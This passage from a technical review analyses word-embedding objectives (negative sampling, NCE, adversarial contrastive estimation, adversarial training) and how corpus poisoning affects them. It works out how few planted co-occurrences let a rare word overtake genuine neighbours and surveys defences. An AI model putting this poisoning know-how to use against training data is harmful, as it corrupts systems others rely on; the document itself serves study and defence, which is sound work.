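These values form a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word. SGNS fits two much smaller tables, the input and output vectors, so that their dot products reproduce the large one. Levy and Goldberg call this implicit matrix factorisation because the program never constructs the large table. For NCE, they give the entries as $\log p(w\mid c)-\log k$. Dyer's version omits $\log k$, but this constant is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect comparisons between words.

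Negative sampling produces scores from which probabilities can be recovered. Ma and Collins show that adding $\log q(w)$ to each SGNS score and applying the softmax gives $p(w\mid c)$, again if the totals are the same for every context. *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) builds a language model on this principle, training scores to approximate PMI and converting them to probabilities at test time.

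### Margins at prediction time

Suppose a skip-gram model has reached its optimum, and $a$ and $b$ are two words it might predict. Under NCE, the margin of $a$ over $b$ is

$$M_{\text{NCE}}=\log\frac{p(a\mid c)}{p(b\mid c)}$$

Under negative sampling it is

$$M_{\text{NS}}=\log\frac{p(a\mid c)}{p(b\mid c)}-\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}$$

The last term doesn't contain $c$, so if an attacker replaces $c$ with another word, the margin changes by the same amount under both objectives, and only the starting margin differs.

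For example, suppose "coffee" is ten times as common as "cement" in the corpus overall, 200 times as common near "cup", and twice as common near "bucket". When the context word is "cup", the margin in favour of "coffee" is log 200 = 5.3 under NCE and log 20 = 3.0 under negative sampling with $q(w)=p(w)$. Replacing "cup" with "bucket" lowers both margins by 4.6. NCE still ranks "coffee" first, by 0.7, but negative sampling now ranks "cement" first, by 1.6.

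NCE favors common words, which makes a prediction harder to change if the right answer is the more common word and easier if it is the rarer one, so NCE isn't more robust in general. Negative sampling removes this advantage for common words, but adding $\log q(w)$ to SGNS scores when predicting words restores it without retraining. The difference in vulnerability therefore comes from how a program uses the vectors.

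The cancellation is exact only if the scores can reach their optimum for every context. CBOW builds a window's score from one term per word, and such a score generally can't match $\log p(w\mid C)$ for every window $C$. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015), note that for this reason CBOW is not easily described as a matrix factorisation.

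### Ten planted co-occurrences

How training treats common and rare words matters more to an attacker who plants text in the training corpus. Suppose the corpus has $10^9$ pairs, and the context word $c$ occurs in $10^5$ of them. The attacker adds ten pairs of $c$ with a word $w$ that had never occurred near $c$. The table compares a rare $w$, which had 100 pairs before the attack, with a common $w$, which had 100,000.

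| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with $c$ after the attack | 10 | 10 |
| Pairs with $c$ that chance would give | 0.01 | 10 |
| PMI | 6.8 | 0 |
| Best score, negative sampling with $k=5$ | 5.2 | −1.6 |
| Best score, NCE | −9.2 | −9.2 |

For the common word, ten pairs with $c$ are exactly what chance would give, so the attacker has only made that word and $c$ look unrelated. For the rare word, ten pairs are about 900 times what chance would give. NCE gives both words the same score, $\log p(w\mid c)=-9.2$, because each appears in ten of the roughly 100,000 pairs that contain $c$.

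A genuine neighbour of $c$ that occurs with it 1,000 times, and in 100,000 pairs altogether, has a PMI of 4.6. Under negative sampling, two planted pairs are enough for the rare planted word to overtake this neighbour. Under NCE, the neighbour scores −4.6, and the attacker would need more than 1,000 planted pairs.

The attacker can move the score by about the same amount under NCE and negative sampling. If $w$ and $c$ already had ten pairs and the attacker adds ten more, the best score rises by log 2, or 0.7, under NCE and by 0.6 to 0.7 under negative sampling. The two objectives differ in where that score ranks among the scores of other words.

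NCE's equal treatment of rare and common words also depends on which word is the input. In the table, the model takes $c$ as input and scores the attacked word. If it instead takes the attacked word as input and scores $c$, the ten planted pairs are ten of the rare word's 110 pairs. NCE's best score is then log(10/110), or −2.4, for the rare word and still −9.2 for the common one. Word2vec users normally keep the input vectors and discard the output vectors. The vector they keep for a rare word is therefore easy to move under either objective, because little other text affects it.

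A minimum word count removes the easiest targets. Levy and Goldberg ignored words that occurred fewer than 100 times. With their window of two words on each side, this excluded words with fewer than about 400 pairs. For a word just above that limit, ten planted pairs would still give a PMI of 5.5.

### Why trained vectors depart from the formulas

Some models add a learned bias $b_w$ to the score of each word. Ma and Collins describe such biases in the language model that introduced NCE to word prediction. If $b_w$ settles at $\log p(w)$, the dot product only has to equal the rest of $\log p(w\mid c)$, which is the PMI. In the example, the rare word would have a bias of −16.0 and a dot product of 6.8, and the common word a bias of −9.2 and a dot product of 0. Both scores are still −9.2, but the dot products are now the PMI values that negative sampling would have produced. GloVe also has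 biases. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan point out that fixing them at the logarithms of the word counts would make GloVe almost equivalent to factorising a shifted PMI table.

The number of dimensions also matters. Levy and Goldberg's proof assumes that every dot product can take any value independently of the others, which, as *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes, requires at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. Levy and Goldberg trained SGNS on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and $k=5$. Its objective was 39.3% away from the best possible value with 100 dimensions and 7.1% away with 1,000.

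Short vectors can't reproduce the whole table, so the errors have to go somewhere, and SGNS tolerates them most for rare pairs. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) expresses this as a weighted least-squares fit to the shifted PMI table. In the derivation of Levy and Goldberg, the net upward pull on the score $s$ of a pair, summed over the corpus, is

$$\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-s)-\frac{k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\sigma(s),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

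The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. For the planted rare pair with $k=5$, the pull is about 5 when the score is 0, but only 0.4 when the score is 3. Raising the score from 3 to 5.2 improves the objective so little that other pairs, which use the same vectors, can easily prevent it. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan suspect that this flattening, along with the weighting, is why SGNS is less biased towards rare words than plain PMI. The true advantage of a rare word is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

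A high score between two words also doesn't place their input vectors close together. *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster et al., 2020) compared the shifted PMI of 250,000 word pairs, with negative values set to zero, to the cosine similarity of their SGNS vectors. The correlation was 0.21. It rose to 0.47 when the comparison used the words' whole rows of shifted PMI values, which measures whether two words appear in similar contexts. An attacker who wants to move one word's vector close to another's therefore has to place the first word in contexts like the second's. Planting the two words side by side does little by itself.

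### Which words push the context vector

The optimum is where training would end if it could run long enough. To see what happens on the way there, take one CBOW window with the averaged context vector $h$, the observed word $w$ and the noise words $n_1,\dots,n_k$. The loss under negative sampling is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(h\cdot v_w)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-h\cdot v_{n_j})$$

and its gradient with respect to $h$ is

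$$\nabla_h\ell=-\big(1-\sigma(h\cdot v_w)\big)\,v_w+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma(h\cdot v_{n_j})\,v_{n_j}$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the observed word pulls $h$ towards its output vector, with a strength equal to the probability that the model wrongly assigned to "noise". Each noise word pushes $h$ away from its own output vector, with a strength equal to the probability that the model wrongly assigned to "observed". The other words in the vocabulary have no effect, whereas under the full softmax every word pushes a little.

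In the coffee example, $h$ is (1.5, 0.25), so "coffee" scores 3 and pulls with a strength of 0.05. If "cement" is drawn as a noise word, it scores 0.5 and pushes with a strength of 0.62. "Bicycle", with a made-up output vector of (−1, −2), scores −2 and pushes with a strength of 0.12. A noise word with a score of −5 would push with a strength of only 0.007, so drawing it would have almost no effect on training.

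NCE has the same gradient, except that it subtracts $\log(k\,q(x))$ from the score of each word $x$ before applying $\sigma$. For a rare word, this term is a large negative number, so subtracting it raises the probability of "observed". At the same score, a rare word therefore contributes a smaller gradient when it is the observed word and a larger one when it is noise, which keeps the scores of rare words down.

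Most randomly drawn noise words are easy ones like "bicycle" rather than hard ones like "cement". If "cement" makes up one in 100,000 draws and $k$ is 5, it appears as noise in about one window in 20,000, regardless of the window's topic. In *Does Negative Sampling Matter?*, a review of the method across several fields, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain that noise examples close to the right answer contribute more to the gradient and force a model to learn finer distinctions. With easy noise words, the model is trained mostly to distinguish coffee from words like "bicycle" and rarely from "tea", so the output vectors of close rivals can stay poorly separated. One remedy is to have a second model choose harder noise words.

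The direction of the difference $v_a-v_b$ affects vulnerability more than its length. If training halves the difference without changing its direction, the margin and the effect of every swap both halve, so the same swaps flip the prediction. Poor separation is therefore not a weakness in itself. When training rarely contrasts two words directly, accidents of sampling probably determine more of the direction, much as accidents of word frequency give synonyms different weights in a review classifier. An attacker who has the vectors can search for swaps that exploit this. The attacker can also target a particular rival, while the training loss covers only the rivals in each draw.

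### How many noise words, and how common

At the optimum, the number of noise words $k$ only shifts every score by $\log k$, so it cancels out of every margin. It has more effect in real training, where, according to Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, a larger $k$ both improves the estimate of the noise distribution and makes "noise" a more likely answer for every pair. In Levy and Goldberg's tests with 1,000-dimensional vectors, raising $k$ from 1 to 15 improved SGNS's accuracy on grammatical analogies from 59% to 62.7%.

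The shift by $\log k$ does matter to people who use the PMI table directly, because they usually set negative entries to zero, which gives $\max(\text{PMI}-\log k,\,0)$. *Leveraging Non-linear Dimension Reduction and Random Walk Co-occurrence for Node Embedding* (2026) still describes this method in its review of network representation methods. Under this method, a planted pair has no effect until it occurs more than $k$ times as often as expected by chance. A large $k$ therefore protects common words but leaves rare words exposed. With $k=15$, the attacker in the example would need more than 150 pairs for the common word but only one for the rare word.

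The noise distribution has more influence on rare words. Word2vec draws each word in proportion to its count raised to the power 3/4, which makes rare words more frequent in the noise than in the text. For a general power $\alpha$, the best score becomes

$$s(w,c)=\log p(w\mid c)-\alpha\log\#(w)+\text{constant}$$

After the same ten planted pairs, the rare word in the example scores 6.8 higher than the common word with $\alpha=1$ and 5.1 higher with $\alpha=3/4$. With $\alpha=0$, every word is drawn equally often and the gap disappears. Negative sampling then has the same optimum as NCE apart from a constant, which also vanishes if $k$ equals the vocabulary size. Dyer shows that the two methods are identical in that case.

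Uniform noise seems to be a simple defence for rare words, at least when the model scores them as candidates, but it has practical drawbacks. *On SkipGram Word Embedding Models with Negative Sampling* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2020) found that it trained slowly and gave poor vectors. Noise in proportion to the plain counts also did poorly, which the paper attributes to the classifier training mostly on frequent words. The 3/4 power lies between the two, and developers chose it because it works well, without security in mind. When Levy, Goldberg and Dagan applied the same smoothing to PMI tables, scores rose by more than 3 points per task on average. In a recommender-system comparison by Yang and colleagues, however, the 3/4 power made training converge 1.6 times as fast as uniform noise but reduced performance by 24%.

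### Noise that depends on the word

Word2vec draws from the same noise distribution whichever word the model reads. Wang and colleagues generalised this into a framework they call word-context classification, in which the noise can be any distribution $Q$ over pairs. If $P$ is the distribution of observed pairs and there are $k$ noise pairs for each of them, the best score is

$$s(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{Q(w,c)}-\log k$$

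The only condition is that every pair in the corpus has some chance of appearing as noise. Shifted PMI is the special case in which $Q$ pairs words at random according to their counts.

Wang and colleagues argued that the best noise resembles the observed pairs as closely as possible, because pairs that never occur in real text only train the model to reject nonsense. Drawing realistic noise directly is too slow, so they trained a second network to propose noise words for each input word. They compared this method with standard SGNS, using 100-dimensional vectors trained on 1.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table gives results for standard noise, for a network that proposes noise words without using the input word, and for the most successful of three networks that use it. The first four rows are correlations with human judgements of word similarity, multiplied by 100.

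| Test | Standard noise | Learned, ignores the word | Learned, depends on the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 69.56 | 70.11 | 73.95 |
| MEN | 69.71 | 71.09 | 73.33 |
| SimLex-999 | 30.32 | 32.25 | 34.01 |
| RG | 70.99 | 69.71 | 71.79 |
| Analogies, % correct | 50.64 | 52.11 | 53.45 |
| Finding names in news, $F_1$ | 88.38 | 88.62 | 89.04 |

All three networks that took the word into account did better than standard noise on all ten similarity tests, with one noise word per observed word instead of five. The network that ignored the word did worse than standard noise on two tests. The advantage was less consistent on a 17-million-word corpus with 200-dimensional vectors, where one of the three networks did worse than standard noise on four tests. Training also took more than ten times as long.

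The theory behind these results has a gap. If the noise matched the observed pairs exactly, $P/Q$ would be 1 everywhere and the best score would be $-\log k$ for every pair, so the vectors would contain no information about which words go together. The method presumably works because the second network starts out poor at imitating the observed pairs and never matches them exactly. This also makes the method's effect on planted text hard to predict. If the network learned to propose the attacker's word as noise, the planted pair's score would fall, but so would the scores of genuine rare pairs. Wang and colleagues measured the quality of the vectors but didn't attack them.

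### Comparing objectives under attack

Schuster and colleagues attacked embeddings through their training text, testing GloVe, SGNS and a version of CBOW with hierarchical softmax, which uses no noise words. Differences in attack success between the three could come from their objectives or from other features. SGNS takes one word as input, while CBOW averages several. GloVe has bias terms and outputs the sum of each word's two vectors, while word2vec keeps only the input vector. The sum makes GloVe's similarities depend more on whether two words occur together. This is why Schuster and colleagues found it best to plan attacks on GloVe by counting both direct co-occurrence and shared context words, while counting shared context words alone was slightly better for SGNS.

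None of these studies trains the same model on the same poisoned text with both NCE and negative sampling and compares how often the attack succeeds. The advantage that negative sampling gives to planted rare words is therefore an untested prediction from the formulas. A fair test would have to use the same bias terms and keep the same set of vectors under both objectives, and report rare and common words separately. Separate reporting matters because the formulas predict that a planted pair moves a score almost equally far under both objectives but ranks differently against words of other frequencies.

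## Training against harder noise words

Random noise words are mostly easy for the embedding model to reject, and they get easier as training goes on. In *Adversarial Contrastive Estimation* (ACE), Bose, Ling and Cao (2018) therefore trained a second network, the generator, to propose noise words that the embedding model wrongly accepts. ACE borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake data and another learns to tell it from real data. "Adversarial" here means that the generator and the embedding model compete during training. There is no outside attacker, and the text the model reads is unchanged.

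### The game between the two networks

For an input $c$, ACE draws each noise word $n$ from a mixture of the ordinary noise distribution $q$ and the generator's distribution $g_\theta$:

$$\lambda\,q(n)+(1-\lambda)\,g_\theta(n\mid c)$$

Let $\ell_\omega(c,w,n)$ be the embedding model's loss when it has to tell the observed word $w$ from $n$. The embedding model adjusts its vectors $\omega$ to lower the expected loss, and the generator adjusts its own parameters $\theta$ to raise it:

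$$\min_\omega\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{c,w}\Big[\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{n\sim q}\,\ell_\omega(c,w,n)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{n\sim g_\theta}\,\ell_\omega(c,w,n)\Big]$$

The two networks take turns. The embedding model learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the generator can't, because its output is a choice of word and there is nothing halfway between "bicycle" and "cement" for a gradient to follow. Bose and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. It draws a word, measures the loss that the word causes, and makes the word more likely if the loss was high. The generator moves in the direction

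$$\mathbb{E}_{n\sim g_\theta}\big[(r(n)-r(n^*))\,\nabla_\theta\log g_\theta(n\mid c)\big],\qquad r(n)=\log\big(1+e^{s(n,c)}\big)$$

The reward $r(n)$ is the part of the loss that comes from the noise word. Subtracting the reward of $n^*$, the generator's most likely word, makes the updates less erratic without changing their average direction.

In the coffee example, "cement" scores 0.5 and "bicycle" scores −2, so their rewards are 0.97 and 0.13. If "bicycle" is currently the most likely proposal, drawing "cement" gives a net reward of 0.85, which makes "cement" more likely in this context. The embedding model then learns to reject "cement", which lowers its reward and lets another word become more likely.

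### When the generator collapses

REINFORCE gives the generator information only about the words it draws. If the generator puts nearly all its probability on a few words, the embedding model soon learns to reject those, and the generator cannot find harder ones. Training then continues on the random words in the mixture, so ACE falls back to ordinary noise-contrastive training.

To prevent a collapse, Bose and colleagues add a penalty to the generator's loss:

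$$R(c)=\max\big(0,\;\log m-H(g_\theta(\cdot\mid c))\big)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how widely the generator spreads its choices. The penalty is zero when $H$ is at least $\log m$, the entropy of an even spread over $m$ words. Without such control, the generator collapsed onto a single word during fine-tuning of existing vectors. Similarly, in a test on pairs of general and specific terms, without the penalty and a limit on the size of the weights, the loss on the generator's proposals fell faster than the loss on random ones, so the examples meant to be hard soon became easy.

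### When the noise word is a right answer

In the coffee example, the generator would get the highest reward, 3.05, by proposing "coffee" itself as noise, because "coffee" scores 3. A noise word that is a right answer is called a false negative. Random draws rarely produce false negatives, but a generator trained to find high-scoring words will tend to produce them.

The odds formula from noise-contrastive training shows how much harm this can do. With five random noise words and one from the generator, a word $w$ appears as noise $5q(w)+g(w\mid c)$ times on average for each observed word. Its best score is therefore

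$$s(w,c)=\log p(w\mid c)-\log\big(5q(w)+g(w\mid c)\big)$$

In the earlier example, "coffee" fills the gap 2% of the time and its best score was 3.7. If the generator proposes "coffee" in one draw out of ten, its best score drops to −1.6, so the model does best by classifying a genuine neighbour as noise.

The entropy penalty limits this damage by keeping the generator from concentrating on a few right answers. Where computation allows, Bose and colleagues also look up each noise pair in a table of all the training pairs. If the pair is in the table, they leave it out of the embedding model's training and give the generator a large penalty instead of a reward. They describe using this filter for the general and specific terms but don't mention it for the word-embedding test, where the table would be very large.

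The filter could even help someone who plants text, because a single occurrence of a planted pair in the corpus would exempt the pair from counting as noise. The filter also misses right answers that the corpus doesn't contain. If "mug" never occurs near "poured", the program treats it as a fair noise word there, although it fits as well as "cup".

### Results on word similarity

Bose and colleagues trained skip-gram for one pass over the May 2017 English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 150,000 words. They paired each observed word with five random noise words and one from the generator. They also fine-tuned published GloVe vectors of three sizes. The table gives correlations with human judgements of word similarity, multiplied by 100.

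| Vectors | Rare Word | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, random noise | 18.90 | 31.35 |
| Skip-gram, generator's noise only | 29.96 | 58.05 |
| Skip-gram, ACE | 32.71 | 55.00 |
| GloVe, 50 dimensions | 34.02 | 49.51 |
| The same, fine-tuned with ACE | 35.60 | 60.46 |
| GloVe, 100 dimensions | 36.64 | 52.76 |
| The same, fine-tuned with ACE | 36.51 | 63.29 |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | 41.18 | 60.12 |
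| The same, fine-tuned with ACE | 40.57 | 66.50 |

The skip-gram gain on Rare Word is 13.8 points, or 73% of the baseline. (The paper's text describes the 73% as an "absolute" improvement, and its percentages for WordSim-353 don't match its table.) But the baseline is weak. Skip-gram with standard noise scored 69.56 on WordSim-353 in later experiments by Wang and colleagues, more than twice the baseline's score, though with a different corpus and settings. The one-pass comparison is good evidence that hard noise speeds up learning, but it doesn't show whether the vectors would still be better after full training.

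The GloVe results are more mixed. Fine-tuning helped on WordSim-353 at every size, but on Rare Word it helped only the smallest vectors. The table also has no GloVe vectors fine-tuned with random noise, so some of the gain may come from the extra training on Wikipedia.

The lists of nearest neighbours also show mixed results. The 45th to 50th neighbours of "queen" included "phongsri" and "safrit" with random noise, and "throne" and "abbey" with ACE. But ACE put "tells" and "dead" among the five words closest to "man", where random noise put "stranger" and "person".

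The speed-up is measured per pass over the text. The generator ends in a softmax over the whole vocabulary, the calculation negative sampling was designed to avoid. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that ACE may be slower in wall-clock time.

The clearest sign that hard negatives help the model make finer distinctions comes from a test in which it fills in missing entries in a database of facts. The right answer was among the top ten about 95% of the time with either kind of noise, but hard negatives moved it above the wrong answers closest to it. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the right answer's rank and so depends mostly on the top few places, rose from 0.527 to 0.792.

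### Shopping baskets

*Adversarial Training of Word2Vec for Basket Completion* (Tanielian, Gartrell and Vasile, 2018) uses a similar game to recommend products. The model predicts a product removed from a shopping basket using the remaining products, much as CBOW predicts a missing word. The generator and the embedding model both learn first by ordinary negative sampling, and then the generator supplies all the negatives for the embedding model. Half of the generator's loss rewards it for choosing products to which the embedding model assigns a high probability, and the other half is still ordinary negative sampling with the true product.

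On Amazon baby registries, the adversarial version ranked the missing product first 16.30% of the time, compared with 15.40% for negative sampling and 14.80% for NCE. On 88,163 baskets from a Belgian supermarket, the figures were 35.82%, 34.35% and 29.50%. Adversarial negatives improved the embedding model at first, but by the end the generator was the better predictor. Tanielian and colleagues suggest this is because completing a basket is a generative task. Since half of the generator's loss trains it directly on the right product, it's unclear how much of the final gain comes from hard negatives.

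### False negatives in current search models

Sentence and passage encoders, which turn a whole text into one vector, also learn by telling right answers from wrong ones. According to Yang and colleagues, many of these encoders use the other examples in the same training batch as the wrong answers, or negatives, so they don't need a generator. To get harder negatives, developers of search models usually run an existing model and collect passages that it ranks high for a question but that aren't labeled as answers.

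Many of these passages are correct answers. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two language models to check the negatives in a widely used training collection. They report false negatives for up to 56% of the questions in MS MARCO, the collection's largest dataset, although the counts in their table come to 67%. Relabelling the false negatives as correct answers raised average search quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.508 to 0.515 for one model and from 0.504 to 0.518 for a larger one. Deleting them, which is closer to what ACE does, gave 0.511 and 0.502.

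Most filters need less computation. The page-image search models in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) train only on negatives whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the right answer's. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) uses the same threshold and warns that a model trained only on negatives close to the right answer may fail to learn good general representations. *RzenEmbed* (2025) drops a negative from the loss if it is too similar to the right answer. Thakur and colleagues object that the 95% rule assumes false negatives consistently score above the threshold. The rule presumably also removes some true negatives that score close to the right answer, which are the ones an attacker would find most useful. *ARHN* (2026) still calls false negatives a persistent source of noise.

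### Do hard negatives make a model harder to attack?

Neither Bose and colleagues nor Tanielian and colleagues tested their models against attacks, so any argument for robustness has to rely on theory and on evidence from other kinds of model.

Theory gives some reason for optimism. *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) shows that, in the ranking version of NCE, drawing noise according to the model's own probabilities can reduce the difference between NCE's gradient and that of the full softmax, and that the difference vanishes once the model has learned the true probabilities. ACE's generator produces fairly similar noise. With the entropy penalty active, the best generator for a fixed embedding model draws $n$ in proportion to $e^{r(n)/\tau}$ for some number $\tau$. For high-scoring words $r(n)$ is close to the score, so this is roughly the model's own softmax,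 made flatter or sharper by $\tau$. Words that fit the same contexts, such as "coffee" and "tea", are then often compared in training, and the difference between their output vectors should depend less on chance in the sampling.

But this improves the margin only in contexts like those in the corpus. ACE's generator never changes the context, so the training does not limit how far a swapped context word can move the margin. Hard noise can also separate synonyms. Each time the generator substitutes "mug" where the text had "cup", training pushes the output vector of "mug" away from a context where "mug" also fits. The effect on the input vectors, which matter for context swaps, is indirect and could move synonyms closer together or further apart.

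Experiments on sentence encoders show the same tension. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, trained encoders on dictionary synonyms and definitions, with and without hard negatives made by fixed rules. They measured how well similarity separates correct definitions from negated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hard negatives raised the score from 0.528 to 0.984, while the share of searches with the right definition in the top ten hardly changed (65.7% and 65.1%). However, the same rules produced both the training negatives and the test, so the encoder was tested on the kind of edit it had been trained on. With hard negatives, its success at finding paraphrases of noun phrases fell from 65.5% to 62.3%.

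That small loss fits a larger problem in CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested it with captions such as "brown grass", the wrong "blue grass" and the equally right "chestnut grass". They called a model brittle on an image if it ranked the wrong caption between the two right ones. They tested seven published ways of fine-tuning CLIP with hard negatives, which are captions edited to be wrong, on two kinds of edit. Brittleness rose in 10 of the 14 comparisons, in the worst case from 23.2% to 40.1%. They explain that because every edited caption in this training is wrong, the model can do well just by detecting edits. This prepares it badly for synonym attacks, which edit the words but keep the meaning. In their own model, adding edited captions that were still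 right reduced brittleness on replaced words from 21.0% to 16.9%, but also made the model worse at rejecting wrong captions.

False negatives may add to the weakness. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) argues that image models become easier to attack when training pushes apart pictures of the same kind of object. In its contrastive model, pictures from different classes were on average 1.19 times as far apart as pictures from the same class, compared with 1.98 times in a model trained with class labels.

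Mohr and colleagues also found that hard negatives spread the vectors more evenly, but this may not make a model more robust. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) compared search models and found that those with more evenly spread vectors lost less accuracy when synonyms replaced words in the query. But when they trained a model specifically to spread its vectors, the average similarity between the vectors fell from 0.80 to 0.14 without any consistent gain in robustness.

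The most direct test is in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025). Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues generated 7,000 mostly meaningless documents designed to rank high in a search model, then used them as negatives, training the model to reject them. The success rate of the same attack fell by 7.9% in relative terms, and search quality did not suffer. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and did not test the retrained model against other attacks. Even this modest gain came from negatives built to imitate an attack, whereas ACE's generator only proposes ordinary words for unaltered contexts.

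## Training embeddings against perturbed vectors

At each step, adversarial training finds the small change to the input vectors that would raise the loss most, and trains the model on both the original and the changed vectors. This prepares the model more directly for an attacker who alters its input than harder noise words do, because those words leave the context unchanged.

### The fast gradient perturbation

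Let $x$ be the vectors the model reads, $L(x)$ its loss and $g=\nabla_xL(x)$ the gradient. A small change $n$ raises the loss by about $g\cdot n$. Among all changes of length $\varepsilon$, the one that points along the gradient raises it most:

$$n=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

The model then learns to reduce a combined loss, in which $\lambda$ sets the weight of the perturbed part:

$$L(x)+\lambda\,L(x+n)$$

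The program treats $n$ as fixed while it updates the model, and calculates a new $n$ for the next batch.

In the coffee example, the averaged context is $h=(1.5, 0.25)$. Suppose "coffee" is the observed word and "cement" is the only noise word. The pull of 0.05 and push of 0.62 from the section on noise-contrastive training give a gradient of (−0.09, 1.24). With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the perturbation is (−0.04, 0.50), which moves $h$ almost directly towards "cement" and raises the loss from 1.02 to 1.75.

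Replacing "poured", "hot" and "cup" with "tipped", "warm" and "mug" moves $h$ by 0.32 in total, while replacing "cup" with "mixer" moves it by 1.06. A model that kept its prediction under every change of length 0.5 would keep it after the three synonym swaps, but could still change it for "mixer". This argument for using the method as a defence depends on synonyms having vectors that are close together. Training on one adversarial direction per context also doesn't prove that the model will keep its prediction in other directions.

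### From text classifiers to embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, extended adversarial training from images to word vectors. Their classifier was an LSTM, and they concatenated all the word vectors of a text before calculating the perturbation. A model could make perturbations of a fixed norm harmless by learning word vectors with larger norms, so Miyato et al. rescaled the word vectors to a fixed mean and variance.

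On IMDB film reviews, adversarial training reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, while training with random noise reduced it only to 7.20%. A variant called virtual adversarial training penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the original and the perturbed text. It needs no labels, so it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and its error rate was 5.91%. On the short snippets of the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, the variant had a higher error rate than ordinary training, 19.1% against 17.9%.

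Adversarial training also changed the word vectors. "Bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" after ordinary training and the 19th-nearest after adversarial training. Training pushed the two words apart because a small perturbation could otherwise have turned "good" into "bad" and reversed the meaning of a review.

Miyato and colleagues recommended this method only as regularisation, which means keeping a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. They described it as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary" because a perturbed vector matches no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

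### Skip-gram on a graph

Unlike a classifier, skip-gram has no labels to show which differences between words matter, only neighbouring words. *Adversarial Training Methods for Network Embedding* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2019) applies adversarial training to a skip-gram objective. The base model, DeepWalk, learns a vector for each node of a network. It generates random walks along the links, then treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word. The paper's version learns the vectors using skip-gram with negative sampling, with five noise nodes for each observed one.

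The first experiment measured how fragile ordinary DeepWalk vectors are. The main example was Cora, a citation network of 2,708 research papers, which a classifier sorted into seven categories using vectors perturbed after training. At $\varepsilon=2.0$, with 80% of the papers available for training the classifier, random noise lowered accuracy by 3.35%, while adversarial noise, chosen to maximise DeepWalk's own loss, lowered it by 16.25%. An attacker who targeted the classifier instead could probably lower accuracy further, but would need write access to the stored vectors.

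Adversarial training starts from ordinary DeepWalk vectors. In each pass, the program generates new walks and collects pairs of nodes that occur within five steps of each other. For each batch of 1,024 pairs, it calculates a fast gradient perturbation for every node involved, perturbing both input and output vectors. It then updates the vectors to reduce the combined loss, with $\lambda=1$.

The effect is easiest to see for a single observed pair with input vector $u$ and output vector $v$. The perturbation moves each vector directly against the other, so the score becomes

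$$u\cdot v-\varepsilon\big(\|u\|+\|v\|\big)+\varepsilon^2\cos(u,v)$$

For small $\varepsilon$, training therefore requires observed pairs to score about $\varepsilon(\|u\|+\|v\|)$ higher than they otherwise would, and noise pairs to score lower by the same amount.

The model can meet this requirement simply by lengthening its vectors. Doubling the length of both vectors quadruples $u\cdot v$ but only doubles the penalty, and the loss that Dai and colleagues use has no rescaling step like the one in the text classifiers. Longer vectors would better resist a perturbation of fixed length, but they would not resist swaps any better, because doubling the vectors' length also doubles the distance between two words or nodes.

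#### Smaller perturbations for strong links

Noise on a strongly linked pair could stop the two nodes from getting similar vectors, so Dai and colleagues reduce the perturbation for such pairs. Let $R_{ij}$ be the probability that a walk from node $i$ reaches node $j$ in one step, plus the probability that it does so in two. For a network of $N$ nodes, they calculate

$$M_{ij}=\max\left(\log\frac{N R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}},\,0\right),\qquad \Phi_{ij}=1-\frac{M_{ij}}{\max M}$$

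$M_{ij}$ is a form of PMI with negative values set to zero, and $\Phi_{ij}$ multiplies the perturbations of an observed pair. The most strongly linked pair in the network gets no perturbation, while observed pairs linked no more closely than expected by chance, and all noise pairs, get the full $\varepsilon$.

This rule assumes that the links are genuine. A fake link to a node with few other links would have a high PMI, like a planted pair that includes a rare word, so training would perturb it less than many real links. Dai and colleagues mention earlier attacks that change a network's links but did not run any.

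#### Perturbations towards real nodes

A perturbed vector usually matches no node, so it is hard to say what change to the network it represents. In a second version, Dai and colleagues allow only directions that lead to or from a node's five nearest neighbours. If $d_k$ is the direction from the node to neighbour $k$, with length 1, the perturbation is

$$n=\sum_{k=1}^{5}a_kd_k,\qquad a=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\qquad g=\nabla_aL$$

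One can loosely read this as partly replacing the node with its neighbours. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, point out that in the equivalent method for words, the weights $a_k$ can be negative, so a word may move away from its neighbours.

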